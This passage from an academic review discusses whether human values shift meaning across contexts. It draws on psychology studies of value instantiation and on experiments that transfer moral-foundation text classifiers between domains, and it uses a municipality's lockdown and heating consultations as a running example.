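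Holism also differs from a priority shift, in which a value still counts in favour of an act but something more important outweighs it. Covering for a colleague is loyal whether the colleague is ill or faked a fire inspection. Many people would say that loyalty is a reason to help in both cases, but that safety outweighs it in the second. A holist can say that loyalty is no reason to help in the second case, or that it makes the cover-up worse. A survey that measures only how important people consider loyalty would not detect this difference.

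Critics such as Roger Crisp accept that everyday reasons vary in this way but hold that ultimate reasons do not. The ultimate reason to return a book may be that you borrowed it from its rightful owner, which always counts in favour of returning it. Dancy would answer that rightful ownership is a condition that allows the borrowing to be a reason, not part of the reason itself. Officials don't need to settle this dispute, because a record that contains only "the same rules for everyone" leaves out this kind of information whether it is part of the reason or a condition on it.

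### Typical and unfamiliar examples

In psychology, an instantiation of a value is a concrete case to which the value applies. Maio, Hahn and colleagues (2009), in *Applying the Value of Equality Unequally*, tested whether the instantiation of equality that people have just considered affects how equally they behave afterwards. In the first experiment, 90 psychology students at Cardiff University spent seven minutes listing reasons. One group listed reasons why equality matters when a company chooses between a man and a woman for a senior post. Another group did the same for a right-handed and a left-handed candidate, and a control group listed reasons for liking their favourite drink. All the students then rated how important equality was to them.

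In what looked like a separate study, the students drew lots to join a red or a blue team and divided points between members of the two teams. They would start a quiz with the average number of points that their teammates awarded to their own side, so they had a selfish reason to favour it. A score of 0 meant equal treatment and 72 meant the greatest possible favouritism. Later experiments replaced the list of reasons with a short story about a job interview, and their control groups read no story.

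| Experiment | Participants | After a typical example | After an atypical example | Control group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90 | 34 (women) | 54 (left-handers) | 55 |
| 2 | 60 | 13 (women) | 30 (left-handers) | 43 |
| 3 | 60 | 27 (a Black applicant) | 52 (an applicant with an eye patch) | 53 |
| 4 | 77 | 23 (a Black applicant) | 36 (a left-handed applicant) | none |

In each experiment, people who had considered the typical example favoured their own team less. They did not rate equality as significantly more or less important than the other groups did. They also did not seem to define equality in a way that excluded left-handers, since nearly all of a separate sample of students considered discrimination by handedness unacceptable. In the fourth experiment, Maio and colleagues asked participants what they had aimed for when dividing the points. Those who had read the typical story reported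 less concern with their own and their team's success, and this difference statistically accounted for the difference in behaviour.

These results challenge the second premise because equality had the same rated importance, and apparently the same scope, but people did not apply it equally. The evidence is limited, though, because the experiments tested only one value, mostly in young women, some groups had only about 20 members, and the fourth experiment's result was barely significant. Psychologists have since failed to replicate many other effects in which a brief prompt changes unrelated behaviour. The safer conclusion is that a rating of a value's importance does not show whether people will think of that value in a new kind of case.

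Hanel, Maio and colleagues (2018), in *Cross-Cultural Differences and Similarities in Human Value Instantiation*, asked 630 people, mostly students, in Brazil, India and the United Kingdom to give examples of situations in which particular values mattered. The study covered 23 values from Schwartz's longer list, and each participant answered for four. Some answers reflected local conditions, such as electric fences for family security in Brazil and caste for equality in India. But people within each country also differed widely. Only seven examples in Brazil, seven in the United Kingdom and none in India came from at least half of the people asked about the value.

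The researchers then gave 138 such examples to 677 students in Brazil and the United Kingdom, who matched each to one of six values or answered "don't know". A match counted as correct only if students chose the original value significantly more often than any other answer. The Brazilians matched 94 of 138 correctly and the British 110 of 137, and 86 were correct in both countries. Students often recognised examples that people in their own country had rarely produced. British participants, for instance, seldom thought of saving water as a way to protect the environment, but they easily matched the two.

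Hanel and colleagues take this as evidence that the abstract meaning of the values is similar in the two countries, while the examples that come to mind can differ. If so, most of the differences they found would be in how people apply the values, or only in which examples they think of. But the matching task is too coarse to show that the definitions are the same. People who think fairness means equal shares and people who think it means shares in proportion to effort could both match "equal opportunities for all" to equality when the alternatives include wealth and obedience. A few examples did divide the countries. For "living your own life and not following the crowd", 83 per cent of the British chose freedom, while 84 per cent of the Brazilians chose self-discipline.

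Hanel and colleagues also cite earlier research in which people in Turkey valued equality as much as other Europeans did but gave less support to gender equality. In most of the other countries, people who rated equality highly also tended to support gender equality, but in Turkey the correlation was slightly negative. A policymaker who knew only how highly people in Turkey rated equality would have predicted their views on gender badly. These comparisons show that people who rate a label highly can hold very different views about a case that seems to fall under it. Because the comparisons are between countries, they don't show how much one person's examples change between lockdown and heating.

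### Values defined for one context

If a label carries so little content, one remedy is to make it more specific. This is the argument for the context-specific values that Liscio and colleagues derive from what citizens write about a particular subject. "Energy independence" already contains much of the local judgment that someone would have to add to "security."

A value defined to suit one domain may be useless in another. In their study of pandemic news, van de Poel and colleagues define conformity as the population's willingness to follow measures against COVID-19, whereas Schwartz's conformity covers social expectations of any kind. The narrower definition suits the news articles better, but it doesn't apply to a heat network. It also includes people who followed the measures for reasons other than conformity in Schwartz's sense. Van de Poel and colleagues acknowledge that some may have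 obeyed because they thought the authorities' procedures were just.

Osman and d'Inverno (2024), in *A Computational Framework for Human Values*, try to keep both the general label and the local content. They represent values as a graph, V = (N, E, I). The nodes N are either labels, such as "fairness", or properties that a computer can check. The edges E run from more general nodes to more specific ones, and properties have no edges leading out of them. The function I gives each node an importance or leaves its importance undefined.

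The main example comes from uHelp, an app through which people find help with everyday tasks. A community of single mothers wanted to keep out members who asked for help but never offered any, so they understood fairness as balanced give and take. A program can check this by comparing how often a member asks for help with how often she offers it. It could instead count how often others choose her to help, which gives a different result if nobody accepts her offers. A community that supported older people found this definition unsuitable because many of its members needed help and could not give any. That community understood fairness as an even division of work among the volunteers. An older man who makes ten requests and never volunteers breaks the first community's rule but not the second's.

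In the graph, both definitions sit below "fairness". Osman and d'Inverno require the importance of a general node to be an average of the importance of the nodes directly below it, and in their example they use the simple average. Suppose the single mothers give balanced give and take an importance of 0.8 and an even workload 0.2, while the older people's community gives them 0.2 and 0.8. The importance of fairness is then the same in both:

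(0.8 + 0.2) / 2 = (0.2 + 0.8) / 2 = 0.5

Anyone who received only the top node would conclude that the two communities agree. The lower nodes show the difference, which is a good reason to transfer the whole graph and not just the label. But the model does not explain why the two definitions belong together. Perhaps both communities think that nobody should exploit other people's goodwill, and a single mother who never helps is exploiting it while a frail man of 85 is not. That would be an application difference. The graph alone cannot show whether the communities share this deeper definition, because the top node contains only the word "fairness".

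### Is there still one value?

This gap leads to the main objection to talk of shifting meanings, which is that a shift needs something that stays the same. If "fairness" means an even workload in one community and balanced give and take in another, the word could name two separate values, just as "bank" has separate meanings for rivers and money, and no meaning would have shifted. But it would be awkward to conclude that residents who call a flat heating charge unfair and officials who call it fair are talking about different things and so do not contradict each other. Strict context-specific lists invite the same objection, because two lists with no labels in common give researchers nothing to compare.

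One reply is that a shared label can stand for a family of related definitions. Ludwig Wittgenstein pointed out that the things we call games may have no single feature in common. Board games resemble card games in some ways and card games resemble ball games in others, and these overlapping similarities are enough to make the word useful. Fairness could work the same way, with similarities and a history of argument connecting equal shares, shares according to need, and rewards according to effort.

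The reply needs some limit on what counts as a link, because almost any two things are similar in some respect. Gallie's limit is that the rivals accept a common model. Another test is whether people who use the word differently think each other wrong. Someone discussing river banks wouldn't think a financier was wrong about what a bank is. But residents who object to the flat charge think the officials are wrong about what is fair, and they give reasons the officials can understand, such as the tenant's draughty windows. Both sides are answering the question of how to share a burden among people whose circumstances differ. The lockdown record is good evidence that residents will want that question answered for heating too, but they may answer it differently there.

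## How well value classifiers carry over to new domains

If the hypothetical municipality receives thousands of comments about its heat network, it might reuse the classifier that sorted the lockdown comments, because new labels are expensive. Researchers test such reuse by training a classifier on texts from one or more domains (the source) and comparing its output with annotators' labels in another (the target). Most of their texts are social media posts about American public life, and most of their labels are moral foundations.

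### Six topics and a seventh

Liscio and colleagues ran the first extensive experiment of this kind in 2022, on the seven topics of the Twitter corpus. They treated each topic in turn as the target and the other six as the source, and trained BERT in four ways:

- on the source only
- on the target only
- on the source first and then on the target (fine-tuning)
- on the source and the target together

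They tested all 28 classifiers on both the source and the target. When a classifier's training data came from the topic being tested, they trained it on 90 per cent of the tweets and tested it on the rest, repeating this ten times with different splits. BERT was among the best text classifiers at the time but is now far behind, so the scores are of historical interest. The comparison between the four kinds of training is still informative.

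| Test topic | Micro F1, always "nonmoral" | Micro F1, trained on the other six | Micro F1, trained on this topic | Macro F1, trained on the other six | Macro F1, trained on this topic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All Lives Matter | 0.379 | 0.637 | 0.680 | 0.579 | 0.568 |
| Baltimore protests | 0.648 | 0.632 | 0.714 | 0.292 | 0.235 |
| Black Lives Matter | 0.283 | 0.761 | 0.844 | 0.753 | 0.846 |
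| Hate speech | 0.922 | 0.839 | 0.922 | 0.087 | 0.090 |
| 2016 election | 0.445 | 0.634 | 0.709 | 0.548 | 0.526 |
| #MeToo | 0.279 | 0.543 | 0.594 | 0.513 | 0.559 |
| Hurricane Sandy | 0.264 | 0.492 | 0.653 | 0.386 | 0.446 |
| Average | 0.460 | 0.648 | 0.731 | 0.451 | 0.467 |

Training on the other six topics instead of the target topic lowered average micro F1 by 0.083 but average macro F1 by only 0.016, and it gave the higher macro score on three topics. This is probably because the other topics contain more examples of rare labels. Only 128 election tweets carry the label betrayal, compared with 1,383 tweets on the other six topics, so a classifier trained on election tweets has few examples to learn from. The other six topics also contain roughly six times as many tweets as the target topic, and transfer would probably look worse with equal amounts of training data.

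The hate speech and Baltimore topics distort the averages because most of their tweets are labelled nonmoral. On hate speech, a classifier trained on the topic did no better in micro F1 than a program that always answers "nonmoral". Classifiers trained on the other six topics did worse than that program on both hate speech and Baltimore. Without these two topics, the averages are 0.613 micro and 0.556 macro for training on the other topics, against 0.696 and 0.589 for training on the target topic. The micro gap stays the same, and the macro gap doubles but is still small.

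How well a classifier carries over depends heavily on which topic it was trained on. When Liscio and colleagues trained BERT on Black Lives Matter alone, it scored a micro F1 of 0.641 on All Lives Matter, about the same as after training on all six other topics. When they trained it on Baltimore alone, it scored 0.334, below a baseline that labels everything "nonmoral". No single source topic gave a micro F1 above 0.48 on Hurricane Sandy. These results fit the subject matter, since the two slogans belong to one argument about race and policing, while the other six topics have little to do with a storm. A municipality can't learn from these scores whether lockdown and heating are more like the two slogans or more like a protest and a hurricane.

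### A few hundred labels from the target

Classifiers trained on six topics and then fine-tuned on the seventh did better than classifiers trained on either alone, averaging 0.742 micro and 0.542 macro on the seventh. Most of this improvement required few new labels. Fine-tuning on only 10 per cent of the target topic's tweets, about 440 to 560, matched training from scratch on 90 per cent. This is the most useful result in the experiment for a municipality with an old classifier, because annotators can label 500 comments in a few days.

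Full fine-tuning on the seventh topic improved scores there but lowered the average on the original six from 0.734 to 0.662 micro and from 0.661 to 0.549 macro. Machine-learning researchers call this catastrophic forgetting, because training on new data overwrites what a network learned from old data. The drop was largest after fine-tuning on hate speech, at about 15 points micro and 25 macro, and smallest after Black Lives Matter, whose labels are more evenly spread. Even fine-tuning on 10 per cent of the target data lowered scores by about 4 points micro and 7 macro. The classifiers mostly got worse at detecting moral content. Moral tweets labelled nonmoral rose from 26 to 39 per cent of their errors.

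Forgetting matters only if a municipality needs to classify lockdown comments again, and in that case it can keep a copy of the old classifier. Training on all seven topics together also avoids the problem. It gave 0.733 micro and 0.662 macro on the source topics, practically the same as training on those topics alone, and 0.735 and 0.533 on the target. If the topics required contradictory labeling rules, learning them all would probably have lowered the source scores more. This is mild evidence that the forgetting came from the order of training and not from a conflict between the labels. But tweets often reveal their topic, so BERT could also have learned different rules for different topics.

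### Errors that no annotator shares

Liscio and colleagues also checked whether any annotator had chosen the label that the classifier wrongly predicted. No annotator had done so for 40.2 per cent of errors by classifiers trained on the other six topics, compared with 19.7 per cent for those trained on the target topic and 21.2 per cent after fine-tuning. They call an error not severe if at least one annotator agrees with it, and note that most errors in every setting meet this standard. The standard is generous, because annotators disagree so often that many tweets have a label that only one annotator chose. The difference between settings is more informative. Classifiers trained on the other topics made more errors, and a larger share of those errors matched no annotator's label.

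Confusions between different foundations, such as reading fairness as authority, made up 30.2 per cent of errors after training on other domains and 38.5 per cent after training on the target domain. Nearly all the other errors were mistakes about whether a tweet had any moral content, so the classifiers do not seem to have systematically mistaken one value for another. Unfamiliar vocabulary or a change in how common moral content is could easily cause mistakes of this kind.

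### Correcting for differences between datasets

If unfamiliar language is the problem, source texts that resemble the target should be the most useful for training. Huang and colleagues used this idea in a method called instance weighting. One part of their network uses a source tweet's language to estimate the probability *w* that the tweet comes from the target topic. A second part learns to predict moral labels and multiplies its error on each tweet by *w*, so tweets that resemble the target count for more.

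With BERT, the method raised the average F1 over the seven topics from 0.756 to 0.774. The paper reports improvements of up to 12.1 per cent, but that figure averages over several baselines, including weaker ones. The gain is modest, and the method relies on the doubtful assumption that topics with similar language also express similar values. Huang and colleagues' own comparison of the topics found hardly any such relationship. They also tested the method on 500 tweets about COVID-19 vaccines, where it again beat the alternatives. Two of the paper's three authors labelled those tweets, one checking the other's work.

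The same paper appears to contradict Liscio and colleagues, because BERT trained on the other six topics scored higher than BERT trained on the target for every topic, averaging 0.756 against 0.712. The setup probably explains the difference. Huang and colleagues set aside 80 per cent of each target topic for testing, which seems to have left the target-trained classifiers with little training data. They also dropped tweets on which no label won a majority, whereas Liscio and colleagues kept them as nonmoral, so the two papers' scores can't be compared directly even though both used the same corpus and language model.

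*A Data Fusion Framework for Multi-Domain Morality Learning* (Guo, Mokhberian and Lerman, 2023) combines the Twitter corpus with tweets about COVID-19, tweets by members of the US Congress and sentences from news articles. Its method adds a second classifier to BERT, trained to identify which dataset a text came from. Training pushes BERT towards representations that make the dataset hard to identify but still predict the moral labels. The part of the model that assigns those labels therefore receives more similar input from different datasets. The method needs texts from the target domain, but no labels for them.

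In Guo and colleagues' results, ordinary BERT transferred much better in one direction than in the other. Its F1 score, weighted by how common each label is, was 0.57 when it was trained on the Congress tweets and tested on the COVID-19 tweets, but only 0.10 in the reverse direction. Label frequency explains this gap better than a difference in what people mean by the labels, which would not obviously hurt transfer so much more in one direction. The COVID-19 tweets mostly express care or harm, so a classifier trained on them has few examples of anything else to learn from, while a classifier tested on them can score well by recognising those two labels.

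To deal with this imbalance, Guo and colleagues gave each label *c* a weight:

w_c = (training texts without label c) / (training texts with label c)

If one text in 20 carries a label, missing the label on that text counts 19 times as much as wrongly adding it to another. When trained on COVID-19 tweets and tested on Congress tweets, the method scored 0.12 without this weighting and 0.35 with it.

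The classifier's overall score nearly tripled, but the improvement is less impressive label by label. On a sample of 370 Congress tweets, the weighted version found 97 per cent of the authority tweets, but only 12 per cent of the tweets it labelled as authority were correct. It must therefore have given that label to about 290 tweets, when the annotators had chosen only 36. Its F1 for authority was 0.21, while a program that put the label on every tweet would have scored 0.18. A town that used this classifier to count how many residents appealed to authority would have been badly misled. For subversion, however, the weights raised F1 from 0 to 0.41.

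A classifier trained on other datasets can do worse than a method based on word lists. On the Twitter corpus, a method that compares each text with lists of words for each foundation scored 0.38 without training. BERT scored 0.20 after training on COVID-19 tweets and 0.31 after training on all three other datasets. The full method of Guo and colleagues scored higher than the word lists, at 0.43, only when they trained it on suitable combinations of datasets.

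### Other platforms, other annotators

Moving to another dataset usually changes the annotators and their instructions as well as the subject. Nguyen, Chen and colleagues (2024) give a good idea of how much this matters in *Measuring Moral Dimensions in Social Media with Mformer*. Mformer is a set of five classifiers, one for each moral foundation, built on RoBERTa, a successor to BERT. They trained it on 87,135 tweets, Reddit comments and news sentences, without distinguishing virtues from vices. They measured performance by AUC, the probability that a classifier scores a randomly chosen text with the label higher than one without it. Random guessing gives 0.5, and a perfect classifier gives 1.

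On new texts from the three sources that it had trained on, Mformer reached an AUC of 0.83 to 0.85, depending on the foundation. It then faced four datasets it had never seen:

| Dataset | What it contains | Mformer's AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Moral foundations vignettes | Short descriptions of bad behaviour, written by psychologists | 0.75 for loyalty, 0.95 for authority |
| Moral arguments | Arguments from online debates | 0.81 to 0.86 |
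| Social chemistry | One-sentence moral rules from crowdworkers | 0.70 to 0.80 |
| Moral Integrity Corpus | Moral rules behind chatbots' answers | 0.65 to 0.75 |

Mformer did better on the unfamiliar debate arguments than on news sentences, where its AUC was between 0.71 and 0.75 even though it had trained on that kind of text. Nguyen and colleagues suspect that the news labels are unreliable. Each annotator received an article and a foundation and highlighted any passage that expressed the foundation, and the researchers later split these passages into sentences. This possibility also makes Guo and colleagues' news results weaker evidence about transfer. Every method they tried scored between 0.12 and 0.21 on news, whatever the training data, and unreliable labels would produce that pattern even if the values carried over perfectly.

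Nguyen and colleagues also blame unreliable labels for the weaker results on the two sets of moral rules. In one of their examples, Mformer gave the rule "It's wrong to fight in an unjust war" a high score for fairness, although the annotators had not chosen that label. The annotators may have overlooked it, or they may have thought the rule was about the harm done by war, while Mformer responded to the word "unjust". An AUC does not distinguish between these two kinds of error.

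In *MoralBERT*, Preniqi, Ghinassi and colleagues (2024) trained BERT on tweets and Reddit comments and tested it on 1,509 Facebook posts for and against vaccination. Even with an adversarial method like Guo and colleagues' to make the platforms look alike, the average F1 was 0.24. The same method reached 0.48 when it was trained and tested on a mixture of all three platforms.

Preniqi and colleagues' comparison with GPT-4 suggests that the move to Facebook did not cause the whole drop. GPT-4 worked from a prompt and had not been fine-tuned on any of the three sets of labels, but it also did worse on the Facebook posts, scoring 0.25 on them and 0.31 on the mixture. The posts must have been harder to label, or their labels less reliable. Agreement between the Facebook annotators, measured by a version of kappa, was only 0.32. The training labels were also flawed because the Reddit annotators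 had not separated virtues from vices, so Preniqi and colleagues used a program that measures positive and negative sentiment to divide, for example, care from harm.

### Asking a language model instead

A general-purpose language model can label texts from a description of the task, so it doesn't need labelled examples from a source topic. Early results with this approach were not encouraging. In *Do Language Models Understand Morality?*, Bulla, Gangemi and Mongiovì (2024) trained RoBERTa on one of three groups of Reddit comments, about everyday life, US politics and French politics, and tested it on the other two. RoBERTa did better than GPT-3, which they only prompted, in five of the six transfers. After training on US politics, it scored 0.75 on French politics, against 0.69 for GPT-3. However, comments without moral content account for much of these scores. On the "care" label in French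 politics, RoBERTa scored only 0.23 and GPT-3 0.20.

Chen, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *MoVa*, found the opposite with newer models and a better prompt. Earlier researchers had usually asked a language model about one value at a time. Chen and colleagues, some of whom had also built Mformer, asked GPT-4o-mini about all five moral foundations in a single prompt. On Reddit comments, this raised F1 from 0.21 to 0.43 for authority and from 0.14 to 0.38 for sanctity (also called purity). To find out why, they asked about one foundation at a time but told the model which of the other four it had already found. This helped about as much as the single prompt, so the advantage seems to come from considering the labels in relation to one another. A model asked only about authority may apply that label to a comment that fits loyalty better.

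Chen and colleagues then tested the prompted model on the four datasets that Nguyen and colleagues had used to test Mformer. On three of them, it had a higher AUC than Mformer for every foundation. On the fourth, a set of debate arguments, Mformer was slightly better for loyalty (0.85 to 0.83) and sanctity (0.83 to 0.82). The researchers also fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini itself on Mformer's training data, so the results compare prompting with fine-tuning on the same model, as well as a large model with a small one. With 30,000 examples, the fine-tuned version beat Mformer in 17 of 20 comparisons, one for each foundation on each dataset. But the prompted version without fine-tuning was the best of all the methods in 12 of the 20. Fine-tuning on 50 or 300 examples often made GPT-4o-mini worse on the new datasets, especially for loyalty and sanctity.

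This is compatible with the finding that a few hundred labels were enough to adapt BERT, because Liscio and colleagues took those labels from the target domain. Chen and colleagues took theirs from other datasets and tested the model on a new one. A municipality could therefore make a good language model worse at identifying values in comments about heating by fine-tuning it on a few hundred comments about lockdown.

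The fifth new dataset contains statements of social norms. The prompted model correctly labelled 91 per cent of reworded statements from the domain used to train the fine-tuned models, but only 60 per cent of a set from outside that domain. It was the most accurate system on the second set, and Chen and colleagues had not trained it on either. A model's accuracy can therefore fall by 31 percentage points between two domains even when the model did not learn its labels in one of them. Some of the drop that researchers attribute to transfer when they test fine-tuned classifiers probably occurs because the target texts or labels are harder, regardless of training.

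The method also worked for other taxonomies. Chen and colleagues replaced the moral foundations in the prompt with Schwartz's ten values and used the new prompt to classify answers that language models had given to provocative questions. The prompted models were the most accurate on data from outside the fine-tuned models' domain, scoring 0.87, although the fine-tuned models had been better on their home domain. Mformer also outperformed the prompt on tweets, news and Reddit comments, the sources it had been trained on.

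These studies suggest that fine-tuning teaches a classifier the habits of a particular group of annotators as well as something about values. Fine-tuned classifiers did best where the test labels came from the same annotation project as their training labels, including on the three groups of Reddit comments in Bulla and colleagues' study. They did about as well as a prompted model on the Facebook posts, and mostly worse than one on the new datasets in *MoVa*. The age of the models could also explain part of this pattern, since Bulla and colleagues used GPT-3. The language models of late 2026 are far more capable than GPT-4o-mini and would presumably do better still, though disagreement among annotators limits how much better.

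When Chen and colleagues added definitions of the moral foundations to GPT-4o-mini's prompt, the results did not improve significantly. Perhaps the model had already learned definitions close to the official ones from its training data, or perhaps it made little use of the ones in the prompt. In either case, a town that uses such a model to count appeals to fairness will be relying on the model's definition of fairness, which may not match the residents' own.

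### What a lower score shows

A classifier's F1 score can fall sharply when only the frequency of a value changes. The classifier in the earlier example had an F1 of 0.67 and found 15 of the 20 fairness comments among 200. Suppose that only 4 of 200 comments on another subject express fairness. If the classifier distinguishes the two kinds of comment as well as before, it finds 3 of the 4 and wrongly labels about 11 of the other 196. Recall stays at 0.75, but precision falls from 0.60 to 0.21, so F1 halves to 0.33 even though people mean the same thing by fairness and express it in the same way. AUC does not depend on how common the label is. If it falls as well, a change in frequency can't be the whole explanation, and changes in the wording, the facts that writers leave out or the annotators could all have contributed.

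Huang and colleagues trained a simple word-based classifier on each Twitter topic and tested it on every other topic. Differences between topics in language and in label frequency were each associated with differences in F1 (p < 0.001 and p = 0.003, respectively). Each topic appears in many of the pairs of training and test topics, so the evidence is weaker than these p-values suggest.

A classifier's score can drop even if annotators agree perfectly about definitions, because researchers combine the annotators' votes in different ways. Liscio and colleagues used the majority vote, while Nguyen and colleagues kept a label if at least one annotator had chosen it. At most 7 per cent of the tweets in the corpus express purity or degradation under the first rule, compared with 22 per cent under the second. The tweets and annotators are nearly all the same in both cases, but a classifier trained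 on labels from one rule would score badly against labels from the other.

One project labelled all seven Twitter topics under one set of instructions, which avoids this problem and makes them better evidence about transfer than comparisons between datasets. But because the same definitions are behind every label, the drop of 0.083 in micro F1 can't show a shift in meaning among the people who wrote the tweets. Recovery after fine-tuning would not show one either, because a few hundred labels from the target domain can teach a classifier new vocabulary, new label frequencies or a new definition, and any of these will raise its score.

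A high score is also inconclusive if the target's labels follow the source's definitions. *The Touché23-ValueEval Dataset for Identifying Human Values behind Arguments* describes the data for a 2023 competition in detecting values. The dataset adds 4,780 arguments to an existing collection, drawing on religious texts, newspaper editorials, political debates and other sources. Three crowdworkers labelled each argument for 54 values, using the original collection's method. This is good practice for comparing classifiers, since differences in labelling method can't then explain differences in their scores. But if a religious text and an editorial use the same value in different senses, a classifier that imitates the crowdworkers can still score well on both.

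The municipality could make the same mistake. Suppose it tests its lockdown classifier on 500 heating comments and gives the annotators its 2020 guidelines, which define fairness as the same rules for everyone. The annotators label "every household should pay the same" as fairness, but not "people in draughty flats should pay less". The classifier learned the same definition from the lockdown comments, so its labels match theirs almost every time and it scores very well. Officials would then conclude that few residents had objected to the flat charge as unfair, when for many of them this was the main objection.

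If the annotators instead followed the residents' own usage, the score would fall, but officials would still not know why. To find out, they would need to examine how the classifier identifies fairness in each domain, for example by comparing the words it relies on, as the Tomea method does.

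## Comparing what counts as evidence for a value in two domains

Tomea lists the words a value classifier relies on in each of two domains and measures how much the lists differ. *What does a Text Classifier Learn about Morality?* (Liscio, Araque and colleagues, 2023) applied it to the seven topics of the Twitter corpus. If "equal" strongly suggested fairness in comments on lockdown but hardly at all in comments on heating, Tomea would show a difference in the evidence for fairness, even if people defined fairness the same way in both.

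### From a classifier to a list of words

The method requires a labelled dataset and a trained classifier for each domain. Liscio and colleagues trained seven BERT classifiers, one per topic, each first on the other six topics and then on its own. They then used SHAP, a common technique for explaining a model's predictions, to calculate how much every word in every tweet contributed to each label.

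SHAP relies on Shapley values, which come from game theory and divide a joint payoff among the players who produced it. Here the players are words, and the payoff is the classifier's score for a label. Suppose a classifier gives the text "demand equality" a fairness score of 0.85. It gives "equality" alone 0.55, "demand" alone 0.15, and an empty text 0.05. What "equality" contributes depends on which word comes first:

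- Added to an empty text, it raises the score by 0.55 − 0.05 = 0.50.
- Added to "demand", it raises the score by 0.85 − 0.15 = 0.70.

The Shapley value of "equality" is the average, 0.60. The same calculation gives "demand" 0.20, and the two values add up to the whole rise from 0.05 to 0.85. For longer texts, the average covers every order in which the words could be added. A word that makes a label less likely gets a negative value.

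Tomea turns these values into a lexicon for each label in each domain:

1. It adds up each word's Shapley values over all the tweets in the dataset.
2. It merges words that share a dictionary form, such as "riot" and "riots", and adds their totals together.
3. It converts the totals into z-scores by subtracting the lexicon's mean and dividing by its standard deviation, so that lexicons on different scales become comparable.

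The first step adds up each word's contributions instead of averaging them, so it favours common words. If "equality" contributes 0.60 each time, its total is 60 in a dataset where it occurs 100 times and 6 in one where it occurs 10 times. The z-scores do not remove this difference, because they rescale the lexicon as a whole. A word can therefore look like stronger evidence for a value in one domain only because people use it more often there.

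### Two distances

The *m-distance* compares the lexicons for one label in two domains, A and B. It covers only the *n* words that occur in both. If a₁ to aₙ are their z-scores in A and b₁ to bₙ their z-scores in B, then

m-distance = √[(a₁ − b₁)² + … + (aₙ − bₙ)²] / n

Suppose the lexicons for fairness in the municipality's two consultations had three words in common:

| Word | z-score, lockdown | z-score, heating | Squared difference |
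|---|---|---|---|
| equal | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| everyone | 5 | 3 | 4 |
| afford | 0 | 2 | 4 |

The squared differences add up to 9, the square root is 3, and dividing by three words gives an m-distance of 1.

Liscio and colleagues divide by *n* to favour pairs of domains with a large shared vocabulary. If the consultations shared twelve words that repeated this pattern four times, the m-distance would halve to √36 / 12 = 0.5, although the typical difference per word would be the same. Dividing by √*n* would give 1.73 in both cases. Two m-distances are therefore hard to compare unless the shared vocabularies are about the same size.

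The restriction to shared words is a bigger problem for anyone interested in meaning. "Draughty" and "landlord" might be the best evidence for fairness in the heating comments, but the m-distance leaves them out if nobody used them when discussing lockdown. Something similar may have happened with the label care. Liscio and colleagues note that "rescue" and "donation" are specific to the Hurricane Sandy tweets, while "protect" and "compassion" matter both there and in the All Lives Matter tweets. Hurricane Sandy is the closest of the six other topics to All Lives Matter on care when measured by m-distance, closer even than Black Lives Matter.

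The *d-distance* combines the m-distances for all ten virtues and vices into one figure for a pair of domains:

d-distance = √(m₁² + m₂² + … + m₁₀²)

The m-distances between All Lives Matter and Black Lives Matter range from 1.10 for purity to 1.85 for subversion, and the d-distance is 4.64. (Distances for the Twitter topics are multiplied by 100 here, as in the paper.) The d-distance ranges from 4.62 to 6.84 over the 21 pairs of topics, so the two slogans are near the bottom, as expected. It is more surprising that the closest pair is the 2016 election and Hurricane Sandy, and that the Baltimore protests are far from Black Lives Matter, at 6.23. Liscio and colleagues attribute the large distances for Baltimore and hate speech to a lack of labelled examples. Only 17 Baltimore tweets are labelled authority, and only four hate-speech tweets are labelled fairness, so the classifiers had little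 data for learning a lexicon.

### Checking the distances against people

To see whether people would reach the same conclusions, Liscio and colleagues drew the ten highest-scoring words of each lexicon as a bubble plot, with larger bubbles for higher scores. Crowd workers saw three of these plots at a time, for the same label in three topics, and marked on a six-point scale whether the first was more like the second or the third. Three workers judged each of the 1,050 comparisons. After excluding workers who failed control questions, the researchers had 159 participants.

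The average correlation between the workers' answers and the m-distances was about 0.4. It ranged from 0.31 to 0.50 across topics but varied much more across labels, with 0.74 for fairness, 0.63 for betrayal, 0.20 for authority and −0.05 for purity. A shortage of examples explains little of this variation, because a label's average frequency correlated at only 0.24 with the workers' agreement with Tomea. Liscio and colleagues suggest that some values are harder to identify in text, or that the lexicons for some labels hardly differ between topics. In either case, the low m-distance for purity between the two slogans is not good evidence that their supporters express purity in similar ways.

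Even the result for fairness is weaker evidence than it seems, because the workers judged word lists that Tomea had produced and never saw the tweets. They could have agreed with Tomea's distances even if the lists were full of misleading words. They also saw only ten words per topic, while the m-distance covers thousands. Most of them lived in Europe, and the researchers did not require them to know anything about the American events behind the tweets.

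### Checking the distances against F1

Liscio and colleagues also tested whether classifiers do better on topics closer to the one they were trained on. They ran each classifier on the other six topics and found a correlation of −0.79 between d-distance and macro F1, so scores tended to be lower at larger distances. For the All Lives Matter classifier, ranking the other six topics by closeness gave the same order as ranking them by score.

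This result is less impressive because each classifier had trained on all six topics before finishing on its own. The scores therefore reflect both transfer and how much BERT remembered of the earlier topics, which it partly forgets when it trains on a later one, as Liscio and colleagues found in 2022. In 28 of the 42 combinations, a classifier that had finished on a different topic scored higher than the one that had finished on the topic being tested. For instance, the election classifier had a macro F1 of 0.675 on Hurricane Sandy, while the Hurricane Sandy classifier had 0.539. The election classifier was labelling tweets it had already trained on, whereas the Hurricane Sandy classifier was labelling tweets it had never seen.

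Most of the correlation comes from hate speech and Baltimore, which combine large distances with low scores. Leaving both out and recalculating from the paper's figures weakens the correlation from −0.79 to −0.31, based on only 20 scores. The d-distance may still help predict transfer between topics with many labels, but this experiment gives little reason to rely on it.

### What "subversion" means in two movements

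The word lists are more informative than the distances because anyone can read them and ask why they differ. "Equality" is strong evidence for fairness in both the All Lives Matter and the Black Lives Matter tweets, with z-scores of 21.9 and 27.7. "Looting" is evidence of harm in the All Lives Matter tweets but of cheating in the election tweets, which is at least a hint that people can associate one kind of act with different values.

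Liscio and colleagues pay most attention to subversion, the vice opposed to authority. Words with high scores for subversion include "overthrow" and "mayhem" in the All Lives Matter tweets and "encourage" and "defiance" in the Black Lives Matter tweets. They conclude that subversion has a negative connotation in the first domain and is encouraged in the second.

Two people can agree that protesters who block a road after the police tell them to leave are defying authority, while one admires the defiance and the other condemns it. Their attitudes differ, but they may define subversion the same way. The meaning would have shifted if one of them denied that a peaceful blockade was subversion and said that only violence or an attempt to overthrow the government counts. A researcher could separate attitude from meaning by describing the blockade to supporters of both movements and asking first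 whether it defies authority and then whether it is wrong. A lexicon cannot separate them, because a high score for "defiance" means that the word makes the classifier more likely to predict subversion, whatever the writer thinks of defiance.

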